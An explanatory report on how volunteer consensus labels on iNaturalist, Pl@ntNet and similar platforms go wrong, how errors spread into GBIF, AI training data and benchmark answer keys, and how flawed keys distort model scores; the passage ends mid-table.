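*Consensus Building in On-Line Citizen Science*, by Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to what happens on these platforms. It used 72 bumblebee photos from BeeWatch, a British website where up to ten volunteers identify each bee without seeing the others' answers. None of the photos had reached enough agreement for the site to accept a name. The researchers invited people who had already voted on the photos to look again, and 61 did. The researchers scored the answers against an expert's identification of each bee.

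Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of feedback for a given photo: a pie chart of the votes, a list of votes with ratings of the voters' skill and experience, written comments from other volunteers, or computer-generated text explaining how the suggested species differ.

| What the volunteer saw | Identifications changed | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pie chart of votes | 24.4% | 4.2% |
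| Votes with ratings of the voters | 32.3% | 12.5% |
| Comments from other volunteers | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| Text comparing the species | 26.1% | 11.9% |

Where at least half of the original voters had been right, average agreement rose from 63.4% to 75.9%. Where at least half had chosen the same wrong species, it rose only from 62.9% to 63.9%, so people were not simply joining the majority. If anything, many volunteers were too reluctant to reconsider. Of the 256 identifications they decided not to review, 105 were wrong.

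Ratings of other voters produced the largest gain of any feedback where the majority was right, but no overall gain where it was wrong or where there was no majority. The evidence on wrong majorities is weak, because there were only 16 such photos and 21 responses to them with ratings. Still, it is a reason for caution about marking experts on iNaturalist, since a visible reputation seems to help most when the crowd is already right.

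These volunteers formed their own opinions before seeing anyone else's, and they had an identification guide when they reviewed them. On iNaturalist, the second person sees the first person's identification before voting and can accept it with one click, so the experiment probably understates how much people copy there.

Laboratory studies of other tasks also find that earlier answers influence people, but that people don't simply copy them. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016) found that participants learned from other people's decisions but gave too much weight to their own information. In a medical version of the task, they also considered the other person's authority. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* tested pairs and found that the person who needed less evidence tended to decide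 first and influence the other, which limited the pair's accuracy. The first name on a photo may likewise come from someone who needed less evidence to decide.

A long series of votes can become less informative even when people use earlier answers sensibly. Once the early answers favour one name strongly enough, the next person's best choice is to agree, whatever they see in the photo, so their vote adds no information for later voters. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* models equally able people who answer in turn and try to be right. It finds that, however long the series, their average accuracy is no better than that of five people who vote at the same time.

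Seeing earlier votes can sometimes help, though. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) compared visible and hidden votes on explanations in online courses. In an art course, votes concentrated on fewer explanations when they were visible, and the researchers think this helped students find good ones sooner. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that influence can improve a crowd's answer or make it worse, depending partly on what people believed at the start.

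iNaturalist's identifiers describe both careful checking and copying. In the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a specialist in South African proteas said that an existing name triggers a "better check this" reflex. The same person described a regional habit of agreeing with "our" experts. In *Blog Post Discussion*, one identifier keeps a mental list of "unresponsive blind agreers". Others turn off notifications about agreement because they get so many, so they may never notice that someone has copied them. In 2020 iNaturalist removed the "Agree" button from records that already had Research Grade, but restored it within days because the change was unpopular.

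### What a count of agreeing votes shows

The reliability of agreeing votes also depends on how common the species is. Suppose one photo in 50 shows a rare species and the rest show its common look-alike. Volunteers tell them apart correctly 80% of the time, whichever species is shown. Out of 1,000 photos, 20 show the rare species, and two independent volunteers will both recognise it in about 13. They will also both give the rare name to about 39 of the 980 photos of the common species. Only about a quarter of the records with two votes for the rare species are therefore correct, compared with over 99% for the common species. Real volunteers may be more reluctant to choose a rare name, which would reduce the problem.

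A dissenting vote can be more informative than another matching one. If the second volunteer copies the first half the time, the vote count doesn't show whether a matching name was copied or chosen independently, whereas a different name can only come from someone who judged the photo independently. iNaturalist therefore has good reason to let a single dissenting vote reopen a record with two votes in favour, even when the dissenter turns out to be wrong.

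## How do wrong labels spread through databases and AI models?

On iNaturalist, a wrong name can reach scientists worldwide after two clicks, one by the observer to accept the AI's suggestion and one by a second user to agree with it. The record then goes out in the next weekly export and may help train the next version of the AI. If someone later corrects the name, the correction follows the same route, but it doesn't reach copies researchers have already downloaded.

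### The first click

Suppose a hiker photographs *Castilleja densiflora*, one of about 200 species of Indian paintbrush, and iNaturalist suggests the similar *Castilleja exserta*. This was the most common mistake Bürger and Chory found when they traced the identification history of 105,218 Research Grade records in this genus (*Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist*, 2024). The opposite mistake was much rarer. *C. densiflora* grows only within the larger range of *C. exserta*, so location can't rule out the wrong name. The position of the stigma, the part of the flower that catches pollen, separates the two species, but the hiker may not have photographed it.

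iNaturalist's suggestions depend on more than the photo. As Kueda, in *Computer vision nearby injection*, described the system in 2019, it took the model's top few results, looked up related organisms that people had recorded within 100 km, and added them to the list. It also reordered the list according to how often people had recorded each taxon. A wrong label could therefore affect the suggestions for nearby photos before any model had learned from it. iNaturalist has since added a geographic model, which it updates along with the image model, as Loarie confirmed in the comments on iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa*.

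Existing votes also affect the list. If someone has already identified the subject of a photo as a bee, the site limits its suggestions to insects. This helps when the bee is sitting on a flower, but a wrong first vote can remove the right answer from the list.

The hiker could stop the error here by choosing only the genus. The software could also withhold a name. According to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (2026), Flora Incognita, another plant-identification app, gives no name when its best suggestion scores below 0.2 and offers more than one when the score is between 0.2 and 0.7. In that study, only each app's top suggestion counted, on the assumption that field technicians would not know when to choose a lower one.

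### How often do people accept a wrong suggestion?

There is little evidence on this. iNaturalist puts an icon on an identification if the user picked it from the AI's list. But according to iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?*, the icon doesn't distinguish users who followed the suggestion from users who already knew the name and wanted to save typing.

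*Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) reports interviews with users of a bird-identification app, who said they did not accept every answer. They were more suspicious of rare species than of common ones, compared the answer with what they had photographed or recorded, and looked for other sources. Some ignored answers they couldn't check. But these are self-reports, and the users relied on their knowledge of birds to check answers. Suspicion mainly of rare species also wouldn't have helped the hiker, because the wrong suggestion was the more widespread plant.

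Bürger and Chory report that the first identification matched the eventual Research Grade name in 53.3% of records when it came from an AI suggestion, compared with 48.5% when it did not. A mismatch was not always an error, since about a fifth of all the records were first identified only to genus.

The small difference doesn't show that the AI made anyone more accurate, because people chose when to use it and may have used it on different kinds of plants or photos. The 53.3% figure also doesn't measure the AI's accuracy, because Bürger and Chory did not recheck the final names. If a second user agreed with a wrong suggestion, the record counted as a match.

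Other accuracy figures have a similar weakness. For the comparison in iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, staff took 1,000 random Research Grade observations from each large group and counted a model as correct when it agreed with the community. They excluded observations the model had trained on, but an earlier model may have first suggested some of the remaining names.

On iRecord, the classifier's first suggestion was the correct species for 83% of images, and one of its first three was correct for 89%, according to the Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord*. A user who chose from the top three would have been wrong on the other 11%. The Centre warns that these figures depend on which organisms people photograph and don't apply equally to all groups. The figures also don't show what users did with the suggestions.

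### The second click

The hiker's record now needs one more vote. A second user who knows the genus could stop the error by asking about the stigma. One who doesn't might run the same AI on the same photo, see *C. exserta* at the top again, and agree, in which case both votes would come from the same AI's suggestion.

A user in *Does 'Research Grade' actually mean anything?* called one click on a suggestion and one agreement "a fairly low standard" for sending a record to GBIF. Even so, people caught many mistakes before records reached Research Grade. In the study of paintbrushes (*Castilleja*), 29.5% of the records had earlier carried the name of a wrong species in the genus. That figure excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, which the study could not count.

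People may not have much time to notice wrong labels. Records that started with an AI suggestion took a median of 3.5 days to reach Research Grade, compared with nearly 8 days for other records. For iNaturalist as a whole, the median had fallen to just over 4 hours by 2021, according to earlier research that Bürger and Chory cite. Quick agreement is good for easy species, but for a difficult plant it may mean two people settled the name before a specialist saw it.

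*Quantifying error in occurrence data*, which compares iNaturalist with herbarium collections, acknowledges that the AI probably supplies the first name when the observer doesn't know the group. But it cites research suggesting that the AI influences later identifications less than critics have assumed.

### The weekly export

Once the record is Research Grade, it qualifies for the next weekly export to GBIF if the observer has chosen one of three open licences, one of which is iNaturalist's default. If the hiker had reserved all rights, the wrong name would not have been exported, but for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

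GBIF checks names against its own taxonomy. According to Callaghan and colleagues, when a name from iNaturalist doesn't match, GBIF may accept a close spelling or move the record to a broader group. This can resolve a name that GBIF doesn't recognise, but it can also occasionally change a correct label. The check doesn't help with the hiker's plant, because *C. exserta* is a recognised name for a different species.

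Corrections reach GBIF through the same weekly export. If the community changes the label to *C. densiflora*, GBIF receives the new name in the next update. If a specialist's vote only removes Research Grade, the record no longer qualifies for export, so it should drop out of GBIF's current data until the community agrees on a name.

A correction on iNaturalist doesn't reach files that people have already downloaded. *Automated detection of wild and cultivated plants in citizen science records*, a study of the Cape Town area posted in November 2026, uses 99,408 iNaturalist records extracted in August 2022. It applied much the same agreement rule as Research Grade to the votes as they stood then. Volunteers could have corrected any of those names in the four years since without changing the study's copy.

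Researchers deliberately keep some copies of the data unchanged so they can compare models from different years on the same items, but this also preserves any mistakes in the labels. One such copy is iNaturalist 2021, a fixed set of photos and labels for machine learning. *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* (2026) tests Pl@ntNet's model on 37,160 observations from this set, among other collections.

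Callaghan and colleagues advise researchers to record the download date, the filters they used and the identifier of each observation. The Cape Town researchers could use the identifiers to look up the current names and see which had changed, whereas it would be hard to find the hiker's plant again without its identifier.

Wrong records can also introduce errors into reference lists. One forum user in *Does 'Research Grade' actually mean anything?* described several dozen plants that appear on every botanical checklist for their county because of wrong coordinates or expert misidentifications in another database. Even after the original record is corrected, someone still has to find the lists that relied on it.

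### The next model

iNaturalist trains each model on an export of its data from a particular date, so a correction made the day after has to wait for the next one. That wait used to be long. In 2020, staff expected training on a September export to take about 210 days with the existing setup, as the posts collected in *Computer vision nearby injection* show. By October 2022 they had a faster method, and a new model used data exported only 37 days after the data for the previous one.

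Volunteers can keep some bad records out of training. iNaturalist explained that it added the vote against records that combine photos of different organisms partly because model training assumes all the photos in an observation show one labelled subject. The hiker's photo would pass because it shows one plant.

One record wrongly labeled *C. exserta* would probably do little harm among many correct ones, but the danger grows when many hikers get the same suggestion. Suppose a model can't tell two species apart, and 70% of its training photos have the common species' name and 30% have the rare one's. Its best guess for every new photo is the common species. If half of observers accept that guess and the rest name the plants as before, 85% of the new records will have the common name. The rare species' share of records will fall from 30% to 15%, even though the plant is just as abundant. Unless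 other users correct the labels, training the next model on these records will skew it further toward the common species.

Rare species can also have too few observations to be included in the model. *Castilleja christii* grows in a single population in Idaho, and people often mistake it for more common paintbrushes. Only 10 of its 31 observations since 2021 had reached Research Grade when Bürger and Chory wrote. A taxon needs about 60 observations to be included in iNaturalist's model, so unless *C. christii* had many records from before 2021, the AI could only suggest other species for it.

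### Should the model get a vote?

So far, the AI has influenced labels only through people who accept its suggestions. Lefort and colleagues tested what would happen if the predictions of Pl@ntNet's model also counted as votes on observations. Most of those observations have only one or two votes, so another reliable vote would be useful.

The model first counted as an ordinary user, whose weight grows with the number of species they identify "correctly". Its weight increased drastically until it outweighed the human users.

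Pl@ntNet's formula for weighting votes shows why. If the model voted on other people's observations and matched the label at least once for each of the dataset's 11,425 species, it would be credited with a tenth of them, or about 1,142. Its vote would then have a weight of about 30, compared with about 8 for a botanist who has identified 100 species and 17 for one who has identified 400. It would outvote both botanists together. The model can also vote on all 6.7 million observations, while few people vote on more than a handful. Each time its answer wins, that answer becomes the label and counts as evidence of the model's skill.

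The next model would then learn mostly from the last model's predictions. Lefort and colleagues call this "a dangerous feedback loop" and warn of possible mode collapse, in which a model's answers shrink to a narrow range. They therefore tried three ways of limiting the model's influence.

| How the model votes | Its weight | Can it change the name? | Can it help make a label valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
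| As an ordinary user | Grows with its species count | Yes | Yes, even alone |
| With a fixed weight | 1.7 | Yes | Only with a person's vote |
| Only to invalidate | 1.7 | No | No |
| Only when confident | 1.7 above a chosen confidence, otherwise 0 | Yes | Only with a person's vote |

The fixed weight has to stay within certain limits. The model's weight must be below Pl@ntNet's threshold of 2, or it could validate its own answers. It must also be high enough to invalidate a label from a single user who has only just reached a weight of 2. The label stays valid if that user holds at least 70% of the total, so the model's weight w must satisfy

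2 / (2 + w) < 0.7

This gives w > 0.857, and Lefort and colleagues state the range as 0.85 to 2. They chose 1.7 because more than a million observations have exactly two votes, and they wanted the model to be able to challenge two mistaken users who each have slightly less than the weight needed to validate a label alone. If each user has a weight of 1.95, the model's weight must exceed 3.9 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.67, which they rounded up.

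The model's weight of 1.7 sensibly limits its influence. It can invalidate the label of a lone user who has identified fewer than 27 species, but not the label of a botanist who has identified 100. If its answer differs from a single newcomer's, the observation takes the model's answer as its name, but the label isn't valid.

The model's fixed weight is too low to validate a label alone, but if the newcomer agrees with the model, their combined weight is 2.44 and the label becomes valid at once. The newcomer may have agreed only because the app suggested that name. In effect, the model's answer is then counted twice, and it goes into the training data although no one else has checked it.

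Letting the model only invalidate labels avoids this problem. It can remove a doubtful observation from the training data, and users with enough weight can restore it. But the model can't replace a wrong name with the right one.

The third option lets the model vote only when the probability it gives its answer reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0 it always votes, and at 1 it effectively never does, which leaves Pl@ntNet's existing rule. A threshold of 0.7 gave the best result, seeming to match the botanists' answers most closely while keeping the most data. However, Lefort and colleagues used the same botanists' observations to compare the thresholds and to report the result. As in their test of the four voting rules, the botanists' own votes had apparently helped produce the labels.

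They also warn against using this option as it stands, because the model's confidence is unreliable. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Across all the botanists' observations, Pl@ntNet's model was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its confidence scores indicated. This may partly be because botanists take better photos. On observations where users disagreed, the model was overconfident in its highest-confidence predictions, which made up about half of the total.

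A threshold should be most useful in those cases. But the model may also misidentify photos that users disagree on, and a threshold of 0.7 still lets it vote when it is overconfident. Lefort and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model first, for example by rescaling its scores to match how often it is right. That would make the threshold more meaningful, but the model would still have learned from labels that the same community produced.

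### When the photo is wrong

All these safeguards depend on the photo showing what the observer saw. In 2026 a user posted a photo on iNaturalist that seemed to show a red-winged blackbird in Brazil. According to Guokr's *国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), this would have been the first record of the species in the country. Staff reviewed the photo and found that the bird was an epaulet oriole, which is common there. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* reports that the photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better". The tool had added features of the blackbird.

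Alexander Lees and colleagues described the case in *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI*, a 2026 letter in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. They reproduced the effect by giving Google's Gemini 3 a real photo of an epaulet oriole with the instruction "make this look better". The result, which eBird reprints in its rules on edited media, looks almost exactly like a red-winged blackbird, which belongs to a different genus. Lees and colleagues expected it to fool expert ornithologists and image-recognition models.

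More votes can't correct a label when an edit has changed which species the photo appears to show. A thousand careful birdwatchers could independently identify the bird in the picture as a red-winged blackbird, and they would all be reading the picture correctly. They would need the original photo to discover the error. People could notice this edit from the location, since a North American bird in Brazil attracts attention. An edit that turned one local species into another might go unnoticed.

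According to Guokr, the letter suggests that the AI drifted towards the blackbird because there are far more photos of it than of the oriole. If so, image editors have the same bias towards common species as some identifiers and image-recognition models. Guokr also tested several editing tools, and two drew a head on a black kite photographed from behind with no head visible. When asked to bring out a bulbul's eye, which should be dark brown, one tool made it yellow and another red.

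Smaller changes can be just as misleading. In one of eBird's examples, an AI tool used to enhance a photo of a grasshopper sparrow removed the food from its bill, generated a new lower bill and added a dark stripe beside the throat, which many other sparrows have but this species lacks. eBird warns that its curators could find such an edit very hard to detect. Its media archive also trains the Merlin identification app, so the model could learn a false feature for the species even if the observer names the bird correctly.

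The Irish Examiner reports that users had flagged only about 1,400 of the more than 610 million images on iNaturalist for AI use, or roughly two in a million. But that counts only the images somebody noticed, and the fakes are improving. *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson, 2026) documents a second AI-generated mantis on iNaturalist that was much more plausible than the first, which had impossible anatomy. According to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*, complete fakes are rarer than edited photos, and most people who edit a real photo mean no harm.

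iNaturalist handles the two cases differently. If a picture is wholly or mostly AI-generated, users can flag it, according to iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image*. The site then replaces the picture with a notice and makes the observation Casual, so it no longer qualifies for export to GBIF. It may suspend people who continue after a warning. If someone has altered a real photo, users decide through the data-quality vote whether the record becomes Casual.

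The rules forbid generative fill, AI upscaling, and removing or replacing parts of the organism or scene. iNaturalist allows AI-assisted noise reduction, but eBird accepts it only at very low levels because even the default settings are likely to add false detail. Both sites accept blurry photos. A blurry photo of an oriole is better for identification than a sharp image that makes it look like a blackbird, because the blur at least gives people a reason to be unsure.

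Enforcing the rules is harder. A user in *AI edited vs AI generated images* pointed out that Gemini can check a picture for Google's hidden watermark. The watermark shows that someone used Google's AI, but not whether the AI generated the bird or only edited a photo of a real one.

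## What does a flawed answer key do to an AI system's score?

When an evaluation set gives the wrong name for an organism, every model that identifies it correctly loses a point, and every model that repeats the mistake gains one. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that is right 98% of the time can score lower than one that only repeats the volunteers' answers.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 photos and the answer key gives the wrong species for 50 of them. That is about the error rate implied by iNaturalist's 95% accuracy estimate for Research Grade if every uncertain name were wrong. A model names 98% of the photos correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the volunteers'. It earns points for the 931 it gets right among the 950 correctly labelled photos. It also gets 49 of the 50 mislabelled photos right, but earns no points for them because its answers don't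 match the key. The model scores 93.1%, or 93.2% if its one mistake on the mislabelled photos matches the key.

A second model gives every photo the name the volunteers chose. It is right on 950 photos and scores 100%. A tester who trusted the key would pick the model that makes 50 mistakes over the one that makes 20.

A perfect model would score 95% on this test. To score higher, a model has to repeat some of the key's errors, but a tester who doesn't know about those errors will mistake the extra points for progress.

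The size of the distortion depends on what a model does with the mislabelled items:

score − true accuracy = e × (m − c)

Here e is the share of answers in the key that are wrong. Among the items with a wrong key, m is the share on which the model gives the same wrong answer, and c is the share on which it is right. For the first model, the formula gives 0.05 × (0 − 0.98), so its score is 4.9 points too low. For the second, it gives 0.05 × (1 − 0), so its score is 5 points too high.

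The next table uses the same key and the same assumption that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the volunteers'. It leaves out the rare cases where both make the same mistake.

| Photos the model gets right, out of 1,000 | Score | Answers marked wrong | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.5% | 525 | 25 (5%) |
| 800 | 76.0% | 240 | 40 (17%) |
| 900 | 85.5% | 145 | 45 (31%) |
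| 980 | 93.1% | 69 | 49 (71%) |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 50 | 50 (100%) |

The key's errors hardly matter for a mediocre model. But anyone who studies the 98% model's "mistakes" to find its weaknesses will mostly be studying the volunteers' mistakes. Högberg and colleagues mention the underlying difficulty of using human answers to test systems meant to do better than humans.

The distortion can be far larger for particular species. In the earlier example of the white mushroom *Amanita bisporigera* and its lookalike *A. suballiacea*, only 59 of the 1,807 records were labelled *suballiacea*, while DNA results suggested a true number of about 640. If that is right, and the 59 labels are correct, a model that called every one of these mushrooms *bisporigera* would score 97% but be right only 65% of the time. A model that told the two species apart perfectly would score 68%. The DNA sample may exaggerate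 the problem, but even with a third as many mislabelled records, the perfect model would still score well below the other one.

### Testing on photos that people agreed about

iNaturalist tested its January 2026 model, like earlier ones, on Research Grade observations held out of training. In the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, someone describing the team's own tests explained that they compared the model's answers with the observation taxon and "not to any 'expert' standard". Those tests also included observations that would have been Research Grade if the organism had not been captive.

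A test of this kind leaves out every observation on which people have not agreed. In iNaturalist's first accuracy experiment, that was nearly half the site's observations, since only 534 of 1,000 chosen at random were Research Grade. Many of the others are easy photos waiting for a second vote, but they also include blurred pictures, disputed names and obscure insects. If a model were right on 90% of the Research Grade observations and 60% of the others, it would score 90% on the test but give users the right answer for only about 75% of the photos they upload.

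The test also can't show much about whether a model stops at genus when it should. Few Research Grade photos have a genus as their best answer, so a model that always names a species loses few points. On photos outside the test, the same model could give many over-precise names.

Leaving out hard photos raises a model's score, while errors in the key lower a good model's score. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. The score measures how often the model matches the community's identification on photos where the community reached a consensus.

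That is still useful for iNaturalist's purpose of comparing each new model with the one before. Both models are tested on the same photos with the same key, so a large improvement is probably real. A small one is harder to interpret, because the new model may just have learned more of the volunteers' habits, including their mistakes.

### Pet ferrets in ImageNet

ImageNet shows how a crowd's shared mistakes get into a test. Its makers found the pictures through web searches, and the paid workers who confirmed them had no special knowledge of wildlife. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had 20 experts check 13,450 pictures of wild animals from the validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. They found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong, with error rates of 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. When experts were tied, the label counted as correct, so the true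 error rate may be a little higher.

Nearly all the pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered and mostly nocturnal species, showed pet ferrets in people's houses. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox, and 92% of the pictures labelled "kit fox" showed the young of other foxes. About half of the pictures labelled "leaf beetle" showed other insects, mostly beetles that happened to be sitting on leaves.

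A model trained on pictures from the same searches, confirmed by the same kind of workers, can learn to label a ferret on a sofa as a black-footed ferret, and the test then counts that answer as correct. A model that identified ferrets accurately would be marked correct on about 2 of the 50 pictures. This is why Luccioni and Rolnick warn against treating such errors as random noise.

Some labels were ambiguous even when the picture was clear. Almost 12% of the animal categories overlapped with another, as "tusker" does with "African elephant", so a model could be marked wrong for giving a correct name.

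In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Their software flagged items where a model's predictions suggested that the label was wrong, and five paid workers judged each flagged item selected for checking. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet. Experts also examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures and found many more problems, which raised the ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%. Over half of these additional problems were pictures that two labels fitted equally well.

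Correcting the labels left the order of 34 image-recognition models largely unchanged. But the order changed when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models on only the pictures for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model, fell from first with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes, and that researchers may have favoured designs that did well on the flawed test.

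Part of this reversal may come from how the errors were found. The alternative label that workers could choose came from the software's predictions, which for ImageNet were based on ResNet-50. That model rose to second place on the corrected labels, and ResNet-18 is a closely related model. A model unlike either was less likely to match the suggested correction.

### Letting models find the errors

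The image models in that study are long outdated, but auditors still use models' disagreements with the key to choose which items people should check. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 language models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong in 63 of the 69 cases where the models agreed on a different answer, and their shared answer was right in 61.

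When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong or the models may share a mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, or 8.9%, all the usable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% if their choices had been unrelated. Some of these shared "errors" must be errors in the key, which inflates the figure, but models clearly share mistakes just as volunteers do, so someone who can answer the disputed questions still has to check them.

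### Experts write flawed keys too

Answer keys written by specialists can also contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from specialists in many fields. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, had people and AI check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. It found published evidence that conflicted with about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer fully. Scale AI did its own check and arrived at 18%.

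Both figures are high for questions written by specialists, partly because the makers kept questions that leading models of the time had failed. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and a model can solve 80% of all the questions. It will fail 190 of the 950 questions with a correct key. It will also appear to fail practically all of the 50 with a wrong key, including the 40 it solved. The makers keep these 240 questions, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%. A better model would raise that share further, because it would remove more of the sound questions and still leave the faulty ones.

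In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, some of which needed specialists they didn't have. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when looking for errors and proposing repairs, so some revised answers may be biased towards those answers, although experts made the final decisions.

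Physicists found an even larger effect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), specialists examined 98 physics questions from the exam, all of which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases and the model in only 8. Removing the flawed questions raised the model's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

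Nearly all of that increase came from removing questions. The model was right on the equivalent of about 96 of 202 questions before the audit and 91 of 116 after it. The score after the audit is a better estimate of how well the model answers sound physics questions, but it doesn't show how the model would do on repaired versions of the 86 removed questions.

The exam's makers have since replaced it with a shorter version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and lists the original exam as a legacy test. Scale Labs also offers HLE-Rolling, a copy of the exam that it keeps correcting, for when models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. That ceiling is the highest score a model can get without repeating the key's errors, like the 95% in the 1,000-photo example.

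### When the model is right and the specialist is wrong

The test in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contained errors that quick reviews can't explain. Experts supplied its 50 unpublished problems from current theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. The test covers so many specialties that, according to Chandra and colleagues, no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it. The accuracy of the answer key therefore depended heavily on each contributor having solved their own problem correctly.

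OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to fail several more problems than it actually did. When the physicists rechecked, they found subtle errors in the original human solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The final score was 49 out of 50, and each error left in the answer key would have lowered it by two percentage points.

After the final runs, an automated check also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible. Chandra and colleagues adjusted the key to allow for the conventions the models had used.

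A strong model can still be wrong when it disagrees with an expert. In a version of the test without internet access, Astra dismissed two solvable problems as impossible. Checking disagreements also finds only some of a key's errors. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. Some of the experts had used AI tools while solving their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

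In this case, the people who wrote the answer key were available and could recognise their own errors once the model's answers drew attention to them. But two volunteers who agreed on a weevil's identification three years ago may no longer use the site, and may never have known how to tell the species from its relatives.

### Does the order of models survive?

People usually defend an imperfect key by arguing that tests are mainly used to compare models, and that a key equally unfair to all of them still ranks them correctly. This holds if the models' mistakes are unrelated to the key's. With 5% of the key wrong, models that are right 98% and 90% of the time score 93.1% and 85.5%. Both scores are too low and the gap is slightly smaller, but the better model is still ahead.

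*From Small to Large* (2026) compared 12 language models on medical questions and used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check 612 of the answers. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised every model's score by two to three points. The order stayed the same, except that two tied models moved 0.3 points apart. Claude Opus 5.5 may share blind spots with the models it was checking, and no clinician had yet reviewed its decisions. Many of the flagged questions were merely ambiguous. Among the questions that divided the leading models, it flagged 60 in the end and called the answer plainly wrong in only 4.

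The physics audit gives a more mixed picture. The table shows each model's score before and after Ansari and colleagues corrected six tests.

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did the order change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 39.5 → 87.6% | 26.5 → 90.2% | 46.5 → 89.9% | Yes |
| UGPhysics | 78.3 → 87.8% | 83.0 → 92.1% | 86.5 → 90.9% | Yes |
| PRISM-Physics | 7.5 → 84.8% | 13.0 → 94.6% | 11.3 → 87.8% | No |
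| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 47.0 → 75.7% | 47.3 → 78.7% | 41.0 → 64.9% | No |
| CMT-Benchmark | 53.5 → 85.2% | 61.0 → 87.2% | 50.5 → 78.1% | No |
| CritPt | 28.6 → 78.2% | 32.3 → 87.5% | 17.7 → 54.6% | No |

On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first. Most of the errors came from the scoring software, which sometimes gave no credit for a correct formula written in a different form. In one problem about the tension in a rope, the answer key had √6P/18 and the model's answer was the equivalent P/(3√6).

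The two changes in ranking are weak evidence, though. On the first four tests in the table, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every time, so they removed flawed questions that had hurt this model but not those that had hurt only the others. This favored GPT-5.6-Sol, which moved into first place both times. Its corrected lead over Gemini on PHYBench is also less than one question out of 87.

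Even where the models' ranking stayed the same, their scores were badly misleading about what they could do. Someone deciding whether a model is good enough to use needs to know whether it solves half of the valid physics problems or more than three quarters of them, and can't work that out from knowing that it beat two other models.

A flawed key is most likely to rank two models in the wrong order when one of them has learned from the people who wrote the key. The 98% model above scores 93.1%. A model trained on the same volunteers' labels that is right on only 95% of the correctly labelled photos will still score higher if it repeats more than 57% of the key's mistakes. Its true accuracy could then be at most about 92%. A plant-identification model trained on Pl@ntNet's labels might have this advantage over an outside model if the testers also took their key from Pl@ntNet.

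The formula for the distortion also shows how large a gap between two models must be to guarantee their order. If a share e of the key's answers is wrong, any model's score can be off by at most e in either direction, so a model that scores more than 2e above another did better on those items. With 5% of the key wrong, the gap has to exceed 10 points. If two leading models are 2 points apart, their order is guaranteed only if fewer than 1% of the key's answers are wrong.

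## How should an evaluation set be built when experts are few?

A few experts can't label 10,000 photos, but they can settle the labels that volunteers dispute. They also have to check some of the undisputed labels to estimate how many are wrong, because volunteers will sometimes all make the same mistake.

### Which fields are enough like species identification?

Consensus labels work fairly well for plants and animals because five conditions usually hold.

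| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The question has a right answer that doesn't depend on the voters | A dissenting vote may not be a mistake |
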